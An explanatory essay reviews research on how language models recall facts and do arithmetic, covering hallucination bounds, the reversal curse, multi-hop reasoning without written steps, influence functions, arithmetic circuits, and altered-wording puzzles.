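Even a base model that retained all of its training text would sometimes hallucinate, meaning it would produce plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved this for facts that follow no pattern in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

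The proof relies on an estimate of how many facts the training text lacks. If we remove one statement of a person's birthday from the text at random, the chance that the rest of the text never gives that birthday equals the share of birthday statements whose birthday appears exactly once. If people ask about each person's birthday as often as the text mentions it, the chance that the text lacks the answer to a new question is almost the same. So if 20% of the statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else, about 20% of new questions will concern a birthday that the text never gives. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

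A base model has to guess on those questions, and nearly all of its guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration, which should be close to zero in a base model. If a text contains 100 million statements of birthdays and 20 million of them appear once, s is 0.20. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. The third term is about 0.015, which makes the error rate at least 18%. The third term accounts for chance and is larger in smaller samples. With one million statements and the same share, it is about 0.12, which lowers the minimum error rate to 8%.

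The errors in the bound come from facts that never appeared in the training text. Facts that appeared once only help to estimate how many never appeared, so the bound doesn't imply that models fail on facts they have seen once.

The proof assumes that people's birthdays are independent and equally likely to fall on any date, that each birthday can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no mistakes. Mistakes would probably raise the error rate. The proof does not cover facts that follow a rule, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors in arithmetic or about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Models have still invented many article titles, so the bound explains only some of the false statements that people complain about.

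### Abstaining and searching

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A model gives some answers a higher probability than a blind guess would. In the bound, δ is roughly the difference between how often the model gives those answers and how often the training text does. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because it rewards the model for matching the text.

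A model can lower the floor by giving up this match. Suppose the text always states a date, but the model replies "I don't know" about the 20% of people whose birthdays it has never seen. It then makes no errors, but 20% of its replies are ones the text never gives in such cases, which raises δ to 0.20 and lowers the floor to zero. Training after pretraining can have this effect. For example, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning.

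Chatbots still guess when they don't know a fact, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday scores 0.003 points more on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would lose about nine points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the test instructions.

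If a model can't distinguish the facts it lacks from those it has, abstaining more often may also mean declining questions it could answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six open models on invented terms. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed. The models that declined more often on invented terms also tended to decline more often on real ones.

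With web search, a model can read a fact instead of recalling it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo three paragraphs from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, its accuracy rose for all questions, especially those about rare facts, even though the search was slightly less likely to find those facts. If a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain.

### Which facts a damaged model loses first

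If training fixes common facts more firmly than rare ones, damaging a model should remove the rare ones first. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested this on eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged each model in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the parameters, setting some parameters to zero, turning off some of the network's units, and removing whole layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which engineers use to make models smaller. Wanda and SparseGPT delete parameters that seem unimportant, and GPTQ stores parameters less precisely. They applied each method at several strengths and evaluated more than 1,100 damaged conditions.

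The researchers defined a fact's survival as the share of damaged conditions in which the model still gave the right answer. They compared only facts that the intact model had answered correctly, so a fact it had never learned couldn't count as lost. They counted frequencies in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For capital cities, the number of documents that mention both country and capital had a median rank correlation of 0.42 with survival, and the correlation was positive in all eight models. For science questions, the frequency of the answer had a correlation of 0.38. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance.

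A third task served as a control. The prompt listed twelve keys, each with a three-digit code, and asked for the code for one of them. The model had to write out an answer using the same damaged parameters as it did for capitals, but this time the answer was in the prompt. The code's frequency in Dolma had a correlation of only 0.08 with survival. If damage simply made common strings easier to write than rare ones, frequency should have predicted survival about as well for codes as for capitals. It did not, so most of the frequency effect must come from retrieving the answer from the parameters. However, three-digit numbers may differ less in frequency than capitals do, and a narrow range of frequencies lowers a correlation.

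The damaged models' mistakes fit the Bayes argument about ciphers. When a model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one that is more common in Dolma than the right one. Damage weakens the link between a country and its capital, so the capital's own frequency has more influence on the answer. When Wang and Bagci held the capital's frequency constant, the country's frequency made almost no difference.

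Frequency explains only part of which facts survive. A fact's survival under random damage predicted its survival under compression by Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ (correlations of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.58) much better than its frequency did (0.36, 0.37 and 0.23), so something besides frequency must make some facts more secure than others. The form of the answer also mattered more than frequency. Models kept far more of their ability when they only had to choose among options than when they had to write the answer out twice in a fixed format. Their ability to solve addition problems became more fragile with each extra number to add, as we would expect if they used a general procedure with a risk of error at every step. The frequency results cover only two recall tasks with short answers, and they rely on Dolma as a substitute for training text that the models' developers have not released.

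### Facts stated in one order

Whether a model can recall a fact can depend on the order in which the training text states it, which document counts ignore. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description first, as in this example, the model answered questions such as who composed the piece with the right name 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, the model almost never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

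In a test of facts about real people, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When the researchers reversed the questions it had got right, giving the parent and asking for the famous child, it answered correctly 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son.

The versions of the frequency claim make different predictions about this case. If models are pulled toward common answers, the question about the son should be easier, since "Tom Cruise" is far more common in text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", but it isn't. If models rely on lookup, they should fail unless the text gives the fact in the order of the question. That fits the results for invented facts, and Berglund and colleagues suspect that it also explains the celebrity results, because few documents start from the parent. A model with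 a general procedure for using stored facts in either direction would do equally well on both questions. GPT-4 does have such a procedure for facts in its prompt, which it reverses without trouble.

More text alone doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each passage both forward and backward, with names left intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. But models trained this way may still store the two directions as separate facts rather than one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model fill them in. Models learned the reverse direction only if the training had made them predict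 the name that answers the reversed question, and measurements inside the models suggested that they stored the two directions separately.

The effect is much smaller in recent large models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without a chain of thought, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed that order. A chain of thought reduced the gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse when the order was reversed.

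Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model that sees the options, or lists candidates in its chain of thought, could succeed using only the forward direction, by starting from each name and checking whether the known fact follows. Training text may also state many of these facts in both orders. The experiments with invented facts remain a cleaner test because the researchers controlled the order in which each fact appeared.

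### Joining facts without written steps

Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly anyone has had a reason to write down which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, so a model that only looks up answers should fail this question. If ability depends on how often a kind of task appears in the training text, models should also do very badly on it. If models are biased toward common answers, their wrong answers should be common ones, but the bias wouldn't limit how many answers they get right. A model that uses a general procedure would recall Tesla's age at death and then find the element with that number, so it should succeed about as often as it recalls both facts.

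A model that first writes "Tesla died at 86" can use that number in its next step without having to recall it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, prevented this by making models answer immediately. Each question required combining two, three or four facts, and always giving the most common answer would have scored under 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions and 3.9% of the three-fact ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. On four-fact questions, every model scored at or near chance.

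The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which adds no information but gives a model more computation before it answers. Without filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's chain of thought, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with one as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

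Gemini's 60% is too high to be explained by looking up whole answers, but a reliable general procedure would have scored far higher. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and answered 96.8% of the questions that combined them when it could write out its steps. Without written steps, it did worse than Opus 4. Answering without written steps is probably hard because a network passes each token through a fixed number of layers and has to find Tesla's age before it can look for the element. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models retrieved the linking fact but often failed to use it in their later layers.

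Using better-known facts did not consistently improve accuracy on two-step questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The set of better-known facts also had fewer kinds of questions, so familiarity was not the only difference.

These results also settle a January 2023 forecast by Leo Gao that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps. Gao's test was whether any model could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both did so correctly in all 128 attempts. The question had been public for years, so the answer could have been in their training data, but the two models also solved 86% and 89% of newly generated questions of the same type. When the questions also required converting the sum into the name of an element, Gemini 3 Pro answered 36% correctly and Opus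 4.5 answered 7%.

Experiments with invented facts give less support to the idea that models compute answers by a general method. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-step statements about some of the people to the pretraining text. Accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, even for people left out of the later question-and-answer training. For people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, it never exceeded 2%, which shows that the models had learned links between particular people rather than a method they could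 apply to anyone else.

Karmim and colleagues argue that larger models would have the same limit, though their own models had fewer than a billion parameters. Their result may still be compatible with Greenblatt's. The elements, states and prizewinners in Greenblatt's questions appear in many combinations across the web, so a model could have learned to use each of them as a link without seeing the particular chain. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) supports this reading. After further training on invented facts, models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two of them, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. On this account, a model needs training that uses the facts as links, but it doesn't need to have seen the question.

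Language models can have trouble combining facts even when they don't need to recall them. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of those other people was born. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the facts needed for each step and repeated the problem several times in the prompt. Without writing anything before its answer, the model got every two- and three-step question right, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Both tests supply the facts, so the frequency of those facts in the training text cannot explain the difference in results.

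## School mathematics, from word counts to internal circuits

Unlike birthdays, products follow a rule, so anyone who knows the school method can multiply two numbers they have never seen together. People write 24 more often than 23, so a model that depends on examples in its training text should multiply better with 24, while one that has learned a general method should do equally well with both.

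### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number appears in it. They then asked GPT-J thousands of questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. In most runs, the prompt began with a few solved examples. They summarized the results as a gap:

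gap = accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers − accuracy on the rarest tenth

With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the rarest, so it must have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. The gaps widened to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition when the researchers instead counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer.

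Even the rarest numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile, so unfamiliar numerals can't explain why GPT-J does better with common numbers. GPT-J might have stored particular products, such as those in multiplication tables, and stored more of them for common numbers. It might also have learned a method that works better on the numbers that appeared most often in training. Or the common numbers might be easier. The most common numbers in ordinary text tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 takes fewer steps than multiplying by 87. A general procedure with a small risk of error at each step would therefore also do better with common numbers.

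Comparing 23 with 24 removes some of this difficulty, since both have two digits and the school method takes the same steps for each. GPT-J's accuracy on the two still differed by more than 20 points. But this is only one pair, and 24 may have other advantages, such as having more factors. Razeghi and colleagues say they are making no causal claim and may have missed other differences between common and rare numbers.

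Their questions about units of time suggest when frequency matters. To convert decades to years, the model only has to add a zero. With two solved examples, GPT-J got 76.5% of these conversions right, with a gap of 38.8 points. With sixteen it got all of them right, so no gap was possible. It never became reliable at converting minutes to seconds, which requires multiplying by 60. Even with sixteen examples it got only 58.4% right, with a gap of 82.7 points. We would expect this from the Bayes argument about ciphers, since familiarity decides the answer only where the model's own work on the problem is weak. But a model that had memorized the easy conversions would produce the same numbers.

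### Which documents an answer depends on

If GPT-J multiplied by recalling stored products, it should have learned its answers from documents containing those products. Kandpal and colleagues tested the effect of one large batch of documents by training a second model without it, but repeating this for each of millions of documents is impractical.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It gives the change in the model's answer if training had put slightly more weight on one document x:

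influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L(x) is the model's loss on the document. ∇ denotes a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that measure how fast a quantity changes as that parameter rises. H is the curvature of the loss on the whole training text, or how sharply that loss climbs as the parameters move away from their trained values. Dividing by H gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the text.

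For example, suppose a model has a single parameter. Raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2, so ∇L(x) is −2, and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3. If H is 4, the influence is 3 × 2 / 4, or 1.5. If moving the parameter would raise the loss on the other documents ten times as much, H is 40 and the influence is only 0.15. Real models have billions of parameters, which makes H far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

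Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 simple reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked both models to calculate the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured influence on the steps as well as the final answer.

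For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%). The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% for the smaller model and zero for the larger, even though the researchers also counted an answer as found when its steps appeared in separate documents.

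The influential documents for reasoning questions contained methods instead. The top 100 documents included instructions for calculating a slope, in mathematical notation or code, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One set of instructions was a short JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as in the pretraining text overall.

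A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Ruis and colleagues compared all 5 million documents' scores for every pair of questions and found clear positive correlations within most kinds of reasoning task, but almost none between factual questions. We would expect this pattern if the model learned one procedure and applied it to different numbers. A page that teaches the slope formula is useful for any pair of points. Factual questions share no such procedure, so a page about the Beinecke Library doesn't help with a question about Mount Everest.

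Questions of the same type also look alike, and this resemblance alone could have produced the correlation. To test this, the researchers wrote control questions that resembled the originals but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They found that some of the original correlation came from the way the models laid out their steps.

These results are stronger evidence against the idea that models look up whole answers than against the frequency explanation in general. A model that learns to calculate slopes from pages about slopes still depends on the task being common in its training text, but the numbers in the question matter much less. If this is right, counting demonstrations of the method would predict success on such tasks better than counting how often a question or its answer appears.

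The study's main weakness is its sample of five million 512-token documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. A training set of only one trillion tokens would be 400 times larger, so the sample might have missed rare documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to the individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, although these ranked lower. This is a good reply for arithmetic, but for slopes and equations their search of the sample found answers to only three such steps. The absence of answers from the top ranks is therefore weak evidence about those tasks, and the correlations and slope formulas are better evidence.

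The study also used only tasks that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, and its rankings cover only pretraining. Harder problems, with fewer pages explaining how to solve them, might give different results. Ruis and colleagues accept that models sometimes retrieve answers to reasoning questions, particularly when test questions have leaked into the training text.

### A bag of narrow rules

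Influence scores show where a model learned something, but not how it uses what it learned. To find that out, researchers have to examine the inside of the network, which is a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons then transform the information at each token. Each neuron computes one number, its activation. The larger the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the layer's output, and that pattern can make some answers more likely.

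In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this approach on four open models, including GPT-J, but focused on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads any whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that children subtract column by column.

The researchers also ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to find out which parts of the network mattered. They then repeated the first run, replacing one part's activations with those from the second. If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, that part carried information about the problem. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the second half of the network, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

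Most of these neurons followed a rule that a person could describe. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to a property of one of the numbers in the problem, such as being even. No single rule gives the answer. Each neuron adds a little to the score of every number that fits its rule, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. For example, if a second neuron favored results ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would satisfy both rules, and a third neuron that favored results below 165 would put 158 ahead.

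Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by rule and found that 91% of the most important ones matched at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

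They describe the result as a "bag of heuristics", which lies somewhere between an algorithm and memorized sums. A rough count supports the claim that the model does not simply memorize each sum. About 500,000 additions have both numbers and the result at or below 1,000, and Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 neurons in its later layers for most of its additions in this range. Because each neuron responds to a pattern covering many sums, the model can answer problems that were never in its training text.

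But it doesn't answer all of them, as a correct algorithm would. The researchers expected failures where too few rules applied, but the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched slightly more rules on average than the ones it got right. The matching rules gave less support to the correct answer, either because they didn't respond to a problem they should have covered or because they responded too weakly. If the frequency explanation is right, the rules should be weakest for the rarest numbers. GPT-J would be a good model for testing this, since Razeghi and colleagues have already counted the numbers in its training text.

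The bag of rules doesn't seem to have replaced an earlier stage of memorized sums. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. A brief period of memorization could still have come before that. The researchers also chose the types of rule themselves, by looking for patterns that made sense to them, so they might have missed a more unified underlying method.

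### Adding with dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that there is such a method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number a mainly by its size and its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each circle is like a dial with T marks. On the dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. To add the numbers, we turn the dial 6 marks from zero and then 9 more. This makes one full turn plus 5 marks, so the sum ends in 5. The other dials work the same way.

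| Marks on the dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The hundred-mark dial would be enough if a network could read it perfectly, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees would put the reading off by almost three marks. The marks on the ten-mark dial are 36 degrees apart, so with the same error the reading would still be closest to the right digit. A rough reading of the hundred-mark dial and the correct last digit from the ten-mark dial together give 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a network's representation of a number's size is too imprecise on its own for exact sums.

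Researchers first described this method in tiny networks trained on remainders. To test whether a large model uses it, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's internal representation of that number. Inserting the model's full representation of the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and inserting a reconstruction from only the nine values in the formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Attention heads in GPT-J's early and middle layers copy the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

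Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how the network performs a crucial step, turning one dial by the position of another. This step requires multiplication, as in the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The dials also explain multiplication and integer division less well than addition. GPT-J did not apply the method reliably, getting only 80.5% of the sums right. Llama3.1-8B got 98% right, but the dials described its behavior less well.

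The two groups' findings overlap a good deal, though the groups present them as competing. A neuron that favors results ending in 5 responds to the ten-mark dial, and a neuron that favors results between 150 and 180 responds to size. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that about 1% of the neurons do most of the arithmetic. They disagree about whether one method organizes these neurons or many rules work side by side. The evidence for a single method will be incomplete until someone finds the missing step. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be one of several methods a model uses together.

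### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the blocks of neurons with a more readable component that they had trained to imitate them. The parts of this replacement, called features, each respond to something that a person can usually name. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, two groups of features work in parallel:

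1. On the rough path, some features respond to the approximate size of the second number. They feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60.
2. That feature activates another for sums near 92.
3. On the exact path, features for the final digits activate an entry in what amounts to a table, "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and this entry activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. The two results combine. The numbers ending in 5 that are closest to 92 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the answer is 95.

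Schoolchildren would write down 5, carry 1 and add the tens. Claude doesn't need to carry, because the rough path already estimates the whole sum. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method, including carrying. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by training on text where it had to get sums right.

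The table entry is the most informative part of this circuit for the question of frequency. There are only a hundred pairs of single digits, and each must appear in the training text an enormous number of times. A model can therefore compute a sum that nobody has written by combining parts that are all very common, and we could not predict this ability by counting how often the whole sum appears.

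Claude also uses the same entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, where a memorized list of sums in the form "36 + 59 = 95" would be useless. One example was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active as the model predicted the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a typical duration of 38 or 39 minutes to a starting time that ended in 6.

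The readable components only approximate the ones they replace, so the traced circuit may leave out some of what Claude does. The *Polymer* experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the feature and the model's output changed as they predicted. All three accounts of addition also cover only short numbers. To add 12-digit numbers, a model must carry from one token to the next, and neither the dials nor the two paths explain how it would do that.

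### Deleting the directions that few texts use

The formula for influence contains H, the curvature of the training loss. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used an approximation of H to remove memorized text from a model.

Their method relies on the difference between parameter changes that affect many texts and those that affect only one. Suppose we change a model's parameters slightly in some direction, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. If the model uses that combination of parameters for many texts, the average loss rises steeply, so the direction has high curvature. If the model uses it only to recite one passage, the loss on that passage may rise steeply while the average hardly changes. Directions for reciting particular passages should therefore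 have low average curvature.

Merullo and colleagues split the parameters of a layer into components, each of which links a pattern in the layer's input to a pattern in its output. They estimated the curvature of a component as

curvature = μ × λ

where μ measures how strongly the input pattern appears in ordinary text and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. Beginning with the highest values, they kept components until they had 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the others. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training text. They needed examples of memorized text to choose the layers, but not to choose the components.

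Before the edit, the model could complete word for word almost every passage in two sets of memorized text. Afterward, it completed 3.4% of the passages from its training text and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. The researchers then compared its scores on other tasks with the original model's.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
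| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3–16% |

Mathematics came out below the recall of facts in this table, although most people would expect it to be near the top, next to logic. In one school problem that illustrates the failure, the edited model could still plan the solution but got the last sum wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, correctly finding 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, where the original had written 260. On a harder collection of exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about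 26%.

The studies of addition suggest that arithmetic need not be classed as either memory or reasoning, because that choice confuses how many problems a mechanism can solve with how many texts use it. The feature for adding 6 and 9 helps with every sum whose numbers end in those digits, including sums that nobody has written. Most passages of ordinary text never use it, so its average curvature could easily be low. An edit that removes mechanisms that few texts use would then damage arithmetic even if the model had never stored a whole sum, which could explain why the table seems to put arithmetic with memory.

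The school method also combines a memorized table with a general rule, and we say that a child who uses it can add. Whether a model adds by general computation depends on how well it does on rare sums compared with common ones, which the edit doesn't measure.

Merullo and colleagues say that the directions they removed could hold narrow rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues, a precise structure such as the dials, or memorized problems, and that their results don't show which. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The logic scores may overstate how much ability the model kept, because some of the questions, such as whether a Boolean expression is true or false, have only two possible answers, so even a badly damaged model could keep much of its score by guessing.

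The results for facts are closer to what the frequency explanation predicts. The edit hardly affected the model's recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The ranking of facts from rare to common was only approximate and came from a related model trained on different text. Still, the result agrees with Wang and Bagci's finding that damage removes rare facts first.

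### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In 2024, people noticed that several chatbots ranked 9.11 as larger than 9.9 or 9.8. The frequency explanation is that the models can compare decimals but follow a more familiar order from other kinds of text, such as Bible references and software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Alternatively, the models may have no working method for comparing decimals.

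We can separate these explanations by weakening the suspected association and asking the model again. Its answer should improve if it has a working method, but not otherwise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tried this in 2024 on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. It used neuron labels from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model wrote a short description of every neuron in Llama. Neurons linked to Bible verses were active when Llama compared the two decimals. When Transluce suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

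A reader of Transluce's announcement used the same tool on a spelling question. Llama had answered that "berry" has no r's, and neurons linked to Indian cities and currency were active, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the correct answer, two.

In both cases, an association from unrelated text helped cause the error, and Llama could give the right answer without any new training. But the evidence for the decimals is limited because the question has only two possible answers, so any disturbance large enough to change a wrong answer will make it right. A proper control would suppress the same number of unrelated neurons, and would also test the model on which software version is newer, 9.9 or 9.11. If the Bible neurons encode the order in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, suppressing them should make the model worse at the version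 question, where 9.11 is correct.

The example is too famous to be a good test of newer models, since their developers may have trained them on it. A fresh pair such as 7.13 and 7.6 would be better. So would a mixture of decimals, version numbers and verses, because a model that had only learned to reverse its old answer would fail.

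## Famous puzzles with altered wording

An altered variant is a familiar problem changed so that the original answer is wrong and the new answer is no harder to work out. A model that has memorized the problem with its answer will give the original answer, while a model that works through the question will give the new one. A model that can work out the new answer but is biased toward familiar text should sometimes give the original one, and should do so less often as its reasoning becomes more reliable.

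### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of eleven tasks that language models often do well. One was two-digit addition, which they moved from base 10 to less familiar bases such as base 9, where the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 25 and 48 in base 9, we start with 5 + 8, which is one nine with four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 74, whereas in base 10 it would be 73. The researchers used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so a model that gave the base-10 answer would always be wrong.

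When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It mostly understood the instruction to use base 9, because it could name the next number 90% of the time (30 comes after 28, for example). Base-9 sums are slightly harder, since they run to an extra digit more often, but this can hardly explain a 60-point gap.

Scores in the other bases support the frequency explanation. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, while almost nobody uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 got 60.2% right in base 8 and 74% in base 16, but only 56.5% in base 11, even though 11 is closer to 10 than 8 or 16 is. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern when writing programs. Python counts the items in a list from 0, and Wu and colleagues asked for programs in an invented version that counts from 1. On problems where this difference matters, the share of GPT-4's programs that worked fell from 82.5%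 to 40.5%.

But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting, since reciting alone would have scored zero in base 9. When the researchers put sixteen worked examples in the prompt, its base-9 score rose to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have been able to follow most of the method once it saw the steps. Wu and colleagues note that the improvement was leveling off by then, and its base-10 score was still more than 11 points higher.

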